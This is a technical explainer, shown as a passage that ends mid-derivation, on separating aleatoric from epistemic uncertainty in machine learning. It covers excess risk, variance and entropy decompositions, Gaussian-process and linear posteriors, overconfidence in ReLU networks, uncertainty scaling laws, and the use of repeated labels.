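# Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in predicting a model's own errors, and why the whole training set matters

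## Two reasons a prediction can be wrong

In supervised learning, a program called the learner uses examples, each pairing an input with an outcome, to produce a rule for predicting the outcomes of new inputs. Uncertainty quantification is the study of how wrong those predictions are likely to be. Most researchers in the field separate two sources of error. Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the expected loss that even the best possible predictor using the same inputs would have at a given input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of information about how outcomes depend on inputs.

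Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of a person who is just as unsure whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails as whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. The person can look the word up in a dictionary but has no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

The distinction is useful when someone can act on it. More examples of the same kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments in active learning, where an algorithm picks examples for people to label next. Picking examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved the model more than picking at random, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that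 the source of a system's uncertainty may make no difference if the system has to answer at once and can neither abstain nor learn more.

"Aleatoric" means "relating to chance" and "epistemic" means "relating to knowledge". The words first described two rival ideas of probability in the period from Pascal to Laplace, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Risk analysts and engineers later used them to sort the uncertainties in their models. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine learning researchers were using the terms by 2012, and that the terms became popular after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017. For risk analysts, epistemic uncertainty could come from a missing variable or the wrong kind of model. In deep learning, Gruber and colleagues observe, its meaning narrowed mostly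 to uncertainty about parameters, which more training data would reduce.

### Risk and excess risk

Measuring how wrong a prediction is requires a price for each mistake. A loss function ℓ(y, a) sets the price of predicting a when the outcome turns out to be y. For a predictor f, the pointwise risk at an input x is the expected loss over all the outcomes that can follow x:

R(f, x) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x ]

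The Bayes predictor, f\*, makes the prediction with the lowest expected loss at every input. (Despite the name, it need not use Bayesian inference.) Its risk is a floor that no predictor can get under. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, take the height of that floor as the aleatoric uncertainty A(x), and use the distance above it, the excess risk, as their measure of epistemic uncertainty:

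A(x) = R(f\*, x)

ER(f, x) = R(f, x) − A(x)

Squared loss, ℓ(y, a) = (y − a)², makes the split easy to see. Let μ(x) be the true mean of the outcomes at x and σ²(x) their variance. The error Y − f(x) is the sum of Y − μ(x), which is the luck of the draw, and μ(x) − f(x), which is the predictor's own mistake. Squaring the sum gives two squares and a cross term, and the cross term averages to zero because Y − μ(x) does. That leaves

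R(f, x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

The Bayes predictor here is μ(x) itself, so A(x) = σ²(x) and the excess risk is (f(x) − μ(x))². Suppose that after a certain set of weather readings, the next day's temperature averages 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and a model forecasts 24. Its risk is 9 + 16 = 25. Better learning could remove the 16 but not the 9.

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome. Under this loss, A(x) is the entropy of the true outcome distribution (a measure of how spread out it is), and the excess risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the forecast.

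A different training sample would have produced a different predictor f. Gruber and colleagues average the squared error over possible training sets and get the textbook result, which is the sum of the noise, the variance of the prediction across training sets, and the squared bias, which is the squared gap between the average prediction and μ(x). The noise term does not depend on the model. Excess risk therefore reflects both which sample was drawn and any misspecification, meaning that the true relation lies outside the set of hypotheses the learner can represent.

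### What a posterior can estimate

None of these quantities is available to the learner, since computing excess risk requires μ(x), the thing it is trying to find. Bayesian inference offers a substitute. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution p(h) over hypotheses h about how outcomes depend on inputs. Bayes' rule then reweights each hypothesis by how probable it made the training data D:

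p(h | D) = p(h) · p(D | h) / p(D)

The result is the posterior. To predict an outcome at x, the learner averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability. This average is the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, h) p(h | D) dh

The averaging loses information about why the outcome is uncertain. Suppose coin A is fair, and the learner knows it. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, and the learner does not know which. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the prediction is 0.5 and the total variance of the outcome is 0.25 for both coins. The two predictive distributions are identical, so no calculation that uses only them can distinguish the coins.

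One toss is enough to distinguish the coins. Suppose each lands heads. Nothing changes for coin A. For coin B, the two-headed hypothesis gave that result probability 1 and the two-tailed hypothesis gave it probability 0, so the posterior probability that the coin is two-headed is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. We can now predict heads on coin B's next toss with certainty, and the variance falls to zero.

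To see the difference before the toss, one has to look at the hypotheses separately. The law of total variance splits the variance of the predictive distribution into the mean of the variances and the variance of the means:

Var(Y | x, D) = E_h[ Var(Y | x, h) ] + Var_h( E[Y | x, h] )

The mean of the variances is the noise that would remain, on average, if the learner knew which hypothesis was true. The variance of the means measures how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. For a yes-or-no outcome with unknown probability θ, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) writes the two terms as E[θ(1 − θ)] and Var(θ). Coin A gives 0.25 + 0, so all of its variance is noise, while coin B gives 0 + 0.25, so all of its variance comes from not knowing θ.

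Entropy splits in the same way:

H(Y | x, D) = E_h[ H(Y | x, h) ] + I(Y; h | x, D)

The first term on the right is the expected entropy under a single hypothesis. The second is the mutual information between outcome and hypothesis, which is how much we would learn from the outcome about which hypothesis is true. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), an influential early treatment for neural networks, includes both decompositions. The table applies them to the two coins and to a coin C, whose θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

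| | Coin A: fair | Coin B: two heads or two tails | Coin C: any θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean of the variances (noise) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Variance of the means (ignorance) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Total entropy, bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected entropy (noise) | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Mutual information (ignorance) | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |

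The loss function determines whether uncertainty is measured by variance or entropy. Sale and colleagues define total uncertainty as the lowest expected loss the learner can achieve given its posterior, and aleatoric uncertainty as the expected loss if the learner were told the true θ before each prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, which is the extra expected loss from not knowing θ. These definitions give the variance decomposition under squared loss and the entropy decomposition under log loss.

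The variance of the hypotheses' means and the mutual information can disagree. For example, if the outcome is always 0 under one hypothesis and −1 or 1 with equal probability under another, both means are 0, so their variance is zero, even though a single observation would show which hypothesis is right. Mutual information detects the difference because, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) points out, it depends on the full shape of each hypothesis's distribution.

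In the variance version, if the learner predicts the posterior mean, the variance of the means is the excess risk averaged over the posterior, so it is the learner's own forecast of its excess risk. For coin B the forecast is exactly right, because the prediction of 0.5 misses the true θ by 0.5 whether θ is 0 or 1, and the excess risk is 0.25 either way. For coin C, if θ is really 0.9, the noise is 0.09 against a forecast of 0.167, and the excess risk is 0.16 against a forecast of 0.083. The forecasts are correct on average over many coins drawn from that prior, but they can be well off for a particular coin.

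Bickford Smith and colleagues warn more generally that the terms of the decomposition are a model's estimates and may be inaccurate. They tested simple models that allow exact inference and are sure to recover the truth with unlimited data. After few observations, mutual information could still be a poor estimate of how far predictive entropy would eventually fall, though the gap closed as data accumulated. For coin C with θ = 0.9, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, but the actual fall would be 0.53 bits.

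Researchers also disagree about whether coin B is a case of great ignorance. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the same split belief, all on θ = 0 or θ = 1, to show how two definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. Coin B's uncertainty is maximal if measured by disagreement, but close to minimal if measured by the number of hypotheses still possible, since only two remain. Coin C would be the extreme under the second definition. Counting hypotheses reflects how much is left to learn, since one toss would reveal coin B's θ while coin C would take many. But disagreement is more useful for predicting the error of the next guess, because ignorance adds 0.25 to the error on coin B and only 0.083 on average on coin C.

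A neural network's posterior is too complicated to compute, so a common substitute is an ensemble of several models trained separately on the same task. The decompositions still hold arithmetically, with an average over the members replacing the average over hypotheses, but the terms may no longer measure noise and ignorance. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, show that disagreement among M members can add at most log M to the entropy, however strange the input. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and mixed pictures of house numbers into the test set. The house numbers tended to have high total entropy, but their epistemic term was not systematically higher than that of the ordinary photographs. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and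 0.999 across a wide range of methods, meaning that the two estimates ranked inputs in much the same order.

### Noise depends on what the learner can observe

Aleatoric uncertainty is defined relative to the best predictor that uses the same inputs, so the amount depends on what those inputs are. Gruber and colleagues note that someone who could measure a die's starting position and every rotation could work out which number it will show, even though a die is the standard example of chance. The uncertainty about the roll is all aleatoric if nothing is measured, but measuring everything would remove it.

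Their formula for an unrecorded variable Z says how much of the noise a new measurement could explain:

Var(Y | x) = E_Z[ Var(Y | x, Z) ] + E_Z[ (E[Y | x, Z] − E[Y | x])² ]

A bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone repeatedly draws a coin, tosses it and returns it, and the learner sees only the results. Its best prediction is 0.5 and the noise is 0.25, however many tosses it sees. Now suppose each kind of coin has its own colour, and let Z be the colour. The outcome never varies given the colour, so the first term is zero, the second is 0.25, and recording the colour would remove all the noise.

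Recording colours would not make the learner's predictions good at once. At first the learner would know that colour fixes the outcome, but not which colour goes with heads. It would still predict 0.5, and the total variance would still be 0.25, but all of that variance would now be epistemic, and one toss would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman say that, in general, adding features lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

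The law of total variance gives 0.25 for both the bag and coin B. But coin B stays the same from toss to toss, so earlier outcomes carry information about later ones, whereas each draw from the bag is independent of earlier draws.

So an estimate of noise depends as much on the dataset and its columns as on the world. Calling noise "irreducible" is safe only while the inputs stay fixed. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also questions calling epistemic uncertainty "reducible", because it disputes that more data of the same kind must remove it.

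An unrecorded variable can also make the noise look more uniform than it is. Suppose a careful annotator and a careless one each supply half the labels in a dataset, with the same average label but variances of 0.01 and 0.25. If a model isn't given the annotator's identity, its best estimate of the variance is 0.13 for every example. This is 13 times the true variance of the careful annotator's labels and about half that of the careless one's.

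## How parametric and nonparametric posteriors predict error

Under squared loss, a learner can forecast its own excess risk at an input by measuring how much predictions there vary across the hypotheses in its posterior. This forecast depends on which hypotheses the prior allows. A learner limited to straight lines and one that allows any smooth curve can fit the same training data equally well, yet their forecasts can differ by a factor of 100 at an input far from the data.

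A parametric model, such as a straight line, has a fixed, finite number of adjustable numbers however much data arrives, while a nonparametric model's capacity grows with the data. The main example below is the Gaussian process, a prior over functions in which a kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), derives the posterior for both kinds of model.

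### The posterior variance of a line

Suppose outcomes follow y = wx + ε, where the slope w is unknown and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and known variance σ². The prior on w is Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of w after n examples is proportional to

exp( −Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² / 2σ² ) · exp( −w² / 2τ² )

The exponent is quadratic in w, so the posterior is also Gaussian. Collecting the terms in w² gives the reciprocal of its variance, A, and completing the square gives its mean:

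A = Σxᵢ²/σ² + 1/τ²

mean of w = (Σxᵢyᵢ/σ²) / A

variance of w = 1/A

The prediction at x is wx, so its posterior variance is

v(x) = x²/A

The same steps work for a weighted sum of several fixed features φ(x), such as powers of x. The posterior variance is φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x), where A = ΦΦᵀ/σ² + Σₚ⁻¹. Each column of Φ is φ(x) for one training input, and Σₚ is the prior covariance of the weights.

### The posterior variance of a Gaussian process

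A Gaussian process puts a prior on the function's values without going through a slope. Any finite set of these values has a joint Gaussian distribution, here with mean zero, and the kernel k gives the covariances. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel. With a variance of 1 and a length-scale of 1, it is

k(x, x′) = exp( −(x − x′)² / 2 )

The correlation between two function values is 0.61 if their inputs are 1 apart and 0.0003 if they are 4 apart.

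Suppose the learner has one label, y = f(x₁) + ε, and wants to know f(x). Subtract from f(x) the multiple of y that leaves a remainder uncorrelated with y. That multiple is k(x, x₁) / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²). Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so seeing y gives no information about the remainder. The variance of the remainder is therefore the uncertainty that is left:

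k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + σ²)

With n labels, a matrix inverse takes the place of the division:

m(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(X, x)

Here X stands for the training inputs, y for their labels, K for the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and I for the identity matrix. The first term of v(x) is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the training data. Far from every training input, k(x, X) is close to zero, so the reduction is small and v(x) is close to the prior variance.

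### The same data, two forecasts

Suppose the noise variance is 0.04 and the training set has 50 points at x = 1 and 50 at x = −1. One learner uses a line through the origin with a prior variance of 1 on the slope. The other uses a Gaussian process with the kernel above.

For the line, Σxᵢ² = 100, so A = 100/0.04 + 1 = 2,501 and v(x) = x²/2,501. For the process, 50 labels at the same input carry the same information as their average, which has a noise variance of 0.04/50 = 0.0008, so the matrix to invert is only 2 × 2. The table gives the posterior variances for this dataset and for 10,000 points split between the same two inputs.

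| Input x | Line, 100 points | Process, 100 points | Line, 10,000 points | Process, 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0008 | 0.000004 | 0.000008 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.63 | 0.000016 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

At x = 1, both learners have variance near zero. At x = 5, the line's variance is about 0.01, and a hundred times as much data cuts it to 0.0001. The process's variance there stays at 1.0, even with infinitely many points at 1 and −1.

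The reason is how strongly each prior correlates f(5) with f(1). For a line through the origin, f(5) is always five times f(1), so their correlation is 1 and any information about one is also information about the other. Under the process, their correlation is 0.0003. In the extreme case of x = 0, every line in the prior passes through zero, so the line's variance there is zero before any data arrive. The process remains uncertain there, in the gap between the two groups of points.

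The line is also a Gaussian process. Putting the kernel k(x, x′) = τ²xx′ into the Gaussian process formula gives exactly the line's variance. Rasmussen and Williams show that any weighted sum of fixed features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights, is a Gaussian process, and that the squared exponential kernel corresponds to infinitely many features. Extrapolation depends on how many function values are needed to determine the rest. *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation* (Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela, 2005) describes drawing function values one at a time from a process with M features, where M is 1 for the line. The first M values can vary, but they essentially fix all the later ones.

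Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish approximation uncertainty, which concerns the gap between the hypothesis the learner picked and the best one in its class, from model uncertainty, which concerns the gap between that best hypothesis and the Bayes predictor. The line's 0.01 covers only approximation uncertainty. It is the right forecast on average if the truth is a line drawn from the prior, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the truth is curved.

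### What each posterior keeps from the data

In the example, the posteriors for the line and the process both condition on all the training data. They differ in how much of that data a learner has to keep to compute them.

If σ² and τ² are known, the line's posterior depends on the data only through Σxᵢ² and Σxᵢyᵢ. A learner could compute these two numbers, delete all 100 examples, and make the same predictions with the same variances. A model with ten features needs 65 such numbers, regardless of how many examples it is trained on.

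The sum Σxᵢ² doesn't show where the inputs were. It is 100 for four training points at x = 5 and also for 100 points at 1 and −1. The line's variance at x = 5 is therefore 0.01 whether the training set has four examples at that input or none within a distance of 4. In the Gaussian process, the four examples would reduce the variance at x = 5 from 1.0 to about 0.01.

A Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel has no summary of fixed size, because each new training input can add a row and a column to K. Other nonparametric models share this property. Fong (2021), in *The predictive view of Bayesian inference*, discusses the Dirichlet process, a prior over whole probability distributions. After n observations, its predictive distribution for the next one is

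α/(α + n) · F₀ + 1/(α + n) · Σδ(yᵢ)

F₀ is the prior guess at the distribution, α is the weight on that guess, and δ(yᵢ) is a spike at the i-th observation, so each observation has its own term.

An ordinary neural network is at the other extreme. All the training data influence its weights, but training produces a single set of weights, and therefore a single function. A distribution that puts all its probability on one function has zero variance at every input. The network can still output a probability for each class, but it gives no prediction of its excess risk, because there is no second function whose outputs could differ from the first's.

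### The expected error of any fixed predictor

A posterior can also forecast the errors of a predictor that someone else trained. Savvides, Luu and Puolamäki (2024) point out in *Error bounds for any regression model using Gaussian processes with gradient information* that the usual error estimate, the average loss over held-out examples, is the same for every new input, even for two inputs that are very far apart. To get an estimate for a particular input, they average over the functions that could have produced the data.

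Let g be any fixed predictor. Its error on a new outcome at x is the sum of three parts:

Y − g(x) = ε + (f(x) − m(x)) + (m(x) − g(x))

Under the posterior, ε and f(x) − m(x) are independent and each averages zero, so the cross terms vanish, as they did in the split between noise and excess risk:

E[ (Y − g(x))² | x, D ] = (m(x) − g(x))² + v(x) + σ²

If g is the posterior mean, the first term is zero and the forecast is the posterior variance plus the noise. For any other predictor, the forecast also includes the squared gap between its prediction and the posterior mean.

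Now suppose the truth is y = x, and take g(x) = x, the correct line. Its real expected squared error at x = 5 is just the noise, 0.04. With 100 training points whose labels average 1 and −1, the line's posterior mean at x = 5 is 4.998, so its forecast of the error is 0.000004 + 0.01 + 0.04, or about 0.05. The process's posterior mean is 0.0004, since it has returned almost all the way to the prior mean of zero. Its forecast is

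(0.0004 − 5)² + 1.0 + 0.04 ≈ 26

This is about 650 times the real error. The process predicts such a large error because, under its prior, function values at distant inputs are nearly unrelated and are usually within 2 of zero. No observation near x = 5 supports either this forecast or the line's much smaller one. If the truth were y = x³, the data at 1 and −1 would be the same, the predictor g(x) = x would miss by 120 at x = 5, and both forecasts would be far too low.

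Neither formula for v(x) contains the labels, so if the kernel and the noise variance are fixed, v(x) depends only on the training inputs, and the labels affect only m(x). Rasmussen and Williams note that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. It does not hold for posteriors in general. For example, if the prior on a coin's probability of heads is uniform between 0 and 1, the posterior variance is 0.0375 after two heads but 0.05 after one head and one tail.

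Very surprising labels therefore do not widen a Gaussian process's error bars. Savvides and colleagues construct a case with two training inputs at −h and h, labels −1 and 1, and a noise standard deviation of h. With h = 0.01 and the squared exponential kernel, the posterior mean at x = 1 is about 40, although the prior standard deviation is 1. The posterior variance there is 0.39, the same as if both labels had been zero. As h shrinks, the mean grows without limit.

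People often fit the kernel's settings to the data, and then the labels do affect v(x). The usual method is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the training labels. Rasmussen and Williams generated data with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then fixed the length-scale at wrong values and fitted the other settings. With a length-scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89, because a slowly varying function could not follow the data and the model treated the rest as noise. With a length-scale of 0.3, the noise fell to 0.00005 and the function bent sharply to pass through neighbouring points. So the kernel also affects how a model divides its uncertainty between noise and ignorance. In this example, the marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true settings.

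Savvides and colleagues avoid choosing an exact kernel. They assume only that the covariance between two function values depends on the difference between their inputs, that the kernel is smooth enough, and that the user can put upper limits on the function's prior variance and on how steep it tends to be. With both limits set to 1 and one input dimension, a training point at distance d from x guarantees that

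v(x) ≤ (sin²(d) + σ²) / (1 + σ²)

for distances up to π/2, beyond which the limit is 1. With many training points, the smallest of these limits applies. In the example above this gives 0.72 at x = 2, where the actual variance is 0.63, and 1.0 at x = 5. At x = 1 it gives 0.038 against an actual variance of 0.0008, because the bound takes credit for only one of the 50 points there. That is the price of a bound that is cheap to compute and covers a whole family of kernels.

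### Overconfidence far from the data

A model with a finite number of features can predict its own error worse than the straight-line model, whose variance at least grows with distance from the origin. The relevance vector machine is a Bayesian regression model that starts with one bump-shaped feature centred on each training point. Training removes most of these features, so predictions take less compute. Far from the remaining bumps, every feature is close to zero, so the prediction is close to zero whatever the weights are. The posterior variance is therefore also close to zero, which makes the model most certain where it has no data.

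Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela fixed this by adding one more bump at prediction time, centred on the test input. They set the prior variance of its weight to the variance of the training labels. The training points constrain this weight near the data, so the bump adds little variance to the prediction there, but far from the data it adds the full prior variance. Choosing the prior variance by marginal likelihood would usually have removed a bump far from the data, because it does not help explain the labels.

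The original machine can discard the training set and keep only a summary of its weights, but the repaired machine needs the whole training set to estimate its error, because this requires computing how far the data constrain each new bump. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela considered keeping only the points on which the remaining bumps were centred, but the error bars became too wide, since the discarded points might have included some close to the test input.

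They compared both versions with a full Gaussian process on Boston house prices, using about 455 training cases, and on the movements of a simulated robot arm, using 2,000. Negative log density penalises both wrong predictions and wrong error bars, and lower is better.

| | House prices: squared error | House prices: negative log density | Robot arm: squared error | Robot arm: negative log density |
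|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.138 | 0.469 | 0.0043 | −1.216 |
| Repaired machine | 0.135 | 0.408 | 0.0040 | −1.330 |
| Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0.219 | 0.0024 | −1.745 |

On house prices, the repair did not significantly change the squared error but significantly improved the log density, as expected if the error bars were the main problem. The Gaussian process was much better on every measure. Its lower squared error suggests that the relevance vector machine had also discarded too many features to predict well. In the limit of a bump at every possible location, with equal prior variances, the relevance vector machine becomes a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel.

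Newer methods still have this problem. *Adaptive multi-resolution Gaussian processes* (2026) reports that models built from features that are zero outside a limited region severely underestimate uncertainty where there are no observations. To correct this, it adds a single feature that is zero at every training point and grows with distance from those points. The user sets how fast the feature grows, so the size of the added uncertainty again depends on the choice of prior.

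In classification, the same problem appears as a probability that is too close to 1. A ReLU network is a neural network whose units output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, so it divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. An input moved outward from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a last region, where the network's score for one class keeps growing relative to the others. Hein and colleagues proved earlier that, for almost any direction, the probability assigned to that class therefore tends to 1.

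Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens when a Gaussian distribution over the weights replaces the single set of trained weights. For two classes, a standard approximation divides the network's score f(x) by a term that grows with its variance v(x), before converting the result to a probability:

z(x) = f(x) / √(1 + (π/8)·v(x))

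In the last region, f(x) grows in proportion to distance and v(x) in proportion to distance squared. The numerator and denominator of z(x) then grow at the same rate, so z(x) levels off and the probability stays below 1. A Gaussian over the last layer's weights alone is provably enough for this. The approximation also leaves the decision boundary unchanged, so it does not reduce the network's accuracy.

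A probability below 1 can still be much too high. If a classifier's score is wx, and w has a posterior mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then as x grows, z(x) approaches 6.4, which is a confidence of 99.8%. With a standard deviation of 2, the limit would be 83%. But the standard deviation shrinks as training data accumulate, so more data near the origin push the limit back towards 100%, even if they provide little information about distant inputs. Widening the prior lowers the limit, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that it also makes the network underconfident near the training data.

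The same three researchers proposed a repair with infinitely many features in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020). A ReLU feature with its kink at c contributes x − c to the right of c and nothing to the left. If a model has a fixed number of such features with independent weights, its variance far away is a sum of finitely many squares, and grows like x². If kinks continue forever along the axis, an input passes more of them the further out it goes, and the variance becomes

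∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

The denominator of z(x) now grows faster than the numerator, so z(x) falls toward zero and the confidence falls toward 50%. In the example with a mean slope of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, adding this variance lowers the confidence to 84% at x = 10, 63% at x = 100 and 54% at x = 1,000.

Kristiadi and colleagues add the infinite set of features to an already trained network as a Gaussian process with mean zero, so the network's average output does not change. They also extend the guarantee to more than two classes. In the basic version, the added variance depends on distance from the origin, where they assume the data lie. An input in a gap between two groups of training points near the origin would therefore get almost no added variance.

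Guarantees about infinitely distant inputs don't cover moderate distances. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) compared six classifiers on three artificial datasets with known class probabilities. Four used neural networks: an ensemble, an ensemble trained with a loss meant to increase disagreement, a network that outputs evidence for each class, and a network with dropout, which switches off random units to vary its predictions. The other two were nonparametric, a Gaussian process classifier and a mixture model based on the Dirichlet process. All six were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities roughly matched observed frequencies, but none of the four neural methods consistently reported more uncertainty away from the training data. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser caution against generalising beyond their three datasets.

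Grefsrud and colleagues also explain why good calibration does not guarantee caution where data are scarce. Suppose a coin lands heads on its first toss. An estimator that is unbiased over repeated experiments puts the probability of heads at 1, with a variance of 0. With a uniform prior, the estimate is 2/3. The prior biases the estimate towards 1/2, and they argue that such a bias is desirable where there is little data, even though it worsens calibration.

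### How uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate

In the line example, the posterior variance at input x is close to 0.04x²/N for N training points, so doubling the data halves it. This 1/N rate is standard for parametric models, and the standard deviation of a prediction falls as 1/√N. The rate requires the parameters to be identifiable, meaning that different parameter values give different functions. For the Gaussian process, the variance also falls as 1/N at x = 1, where the new data arrive, but it does not fall at x = 5.

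Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, derived the 1/N rate for the entropy of a linear model's predictions and looked for similar patterns in neural networks, where the proof does not apply. They trained image classifiers on subsets of standard datasets, using dropout, ensembles of five or ten networks, or sampling from an approximate posterior. In each case they measured all three terms of the entropy decomposition, averaged over a fixed test set.

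In most of the experiments the averages followed a power law, falling in proportion to 1/N^γ, even when the test images were artificially corrupted. The exponent γ varied with the architecture, the method and the training settings in ways the authors could not predict. With γ = 1, cutting the uncertainty to a tenth takes ten times as much data, but with γ = 0.5 it takes a hundred times as much. Many of the fits on CIFAR-10 used four dataset sizes, from a quarter of the data to all of it, which is a narrow range to extrapolate from.

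Rosso and colleagues also found cases where the epistemic estimate did not fall as the dataset grew. It rose when they combined dropout with an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss. When they fine-tuned Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the estimates stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They suspect that the fine-tuning sets were too small to matter next to the model's original training data. In a GPT-2 model learning modular arithmetic, clear trends appeared only after very long training. They conclude that even large datasets are typically not enough to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. However, they measured how much a network's varied predictions disagree, and a steady fall in disagreement does not show that excess risk falls at the same rate.

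Large networks are also not identifiable, so their weights can remain uncertain even when the function they compute is known. Rügamer (2026) analyzes this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. If the network has more hidden units than it needs, the work of one unit can also be split between two. For example, a unit with an input weight of 1 and an output weight of 1 computes max(0, x). Two units whose input and output weights are all √½ each compute half of that, so together they compute the same function. The sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior on the weights gives both the same density. The same is true of any other split, so a continuous range of weights fits the data equally well.

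Rügamer proves that, with unlimited data from a function the network can represent, the posterior concentrates on that function but remains spread over all the weights that produce it. To check this, Rügamer generated data from a network with five hidden units and sampled the posteriors of networks with 5 to 40 hidden units, using between 64 and 16,384 examples. In the five-unit networks, the variance of the predictions approached zero as the data grew, while the total variance of the weights across equivalent arrangements of the units stayed constant. In the wider networks, the division of each contribution among the units closely matched the predicted distribution.

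Rügamer counts the leftover spread in the weights as epistemic uncertainty. This spread is not epistemic if the term means a lack of information about how outcomes depend on inputs, because all of those weight settings make the same prediction for every input. The quantity to measure when forecasting errors is therefore the spread of the network's outputs. Using the spread of the weights directly can cause problems in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another and some methods protect the weights that seem most important for earlier tasks. Rügamer found that the leftover spread distorted these estimates of importance and restricted later learning too much, and that correcting for it helped the network adapt.

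## Separating noise from ignorance with repeated answers

The error a posterior predicts depends on the prior, and the training data may not show whether the prior is right. Some tasks offer another source of evidence because people can answer the same question more than once, as when two doctors read the same X-ray or several annotators label the same photograph. If their answers are independent, how often they agree helps show how much of a model's uncertainty is noise.

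### Why one answer per input is not enough

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model forecasts 50% for a large group of scans that it cannot tell apart. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split evenly on each one, or half the scans may clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not. If each scan has only one label, half the labels are "yes" either way, so no amount of this data can distinguish the two cases.

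The forecast is also calibrated in both cases, because half of the patients whose scans receive it need a cast. Calibration only constrains the average over inputs with the same forecast. If every scan is clear-cut, the true probability for each is 0 or 1, so the forecast is always off by 0.5, but the errors cancel in the average.

The same thing happens in regression. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that cannot distinguish positive inputs from negative ones. Suppose the true mean at x is x, and the inputs 3 and −3 are equally common. A calibrated model of this kind predicts a mean of 0 at both, with a variance equal to the noise variance plus 9, which is correct for the two inputs together but wrong for each of them.

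Learners usually get around this by assuming that similar inputs have similar outcomes. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites Barber's proof of how little can be learned without such assumptions. If each input appears at most once, any interval guaranteed to contain the true probability 95% of the time must also contain the outcome, 0 or 1, 95% of the time. So the interval for an ambiguous scan can never narrow around 0.5.

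### What a second answer adds

After a first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on a second toss stays at 0.5 for coin A, which is fair, but rises to 1 for coin B, which has either two heads or two tails. Pairs of labels separate the two groups of X-rays in the same way. Ambiguous X-rays get all four combinations of "yes" and "no" equally often, while clear-cut ones get only matching pairs.

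Let θ be the true probability of an answer y, which varies across the inputs that a model cannot tell apart. Two independent answers at the same input are both y with probability θ². Averaging over the group gives

P(y) = E[θ]

P(y, y) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ is the second quantity minus the square of the first:

Var(θ) = P(y, y) − P(y)² = P(y) · (P(y | y) − P(y))

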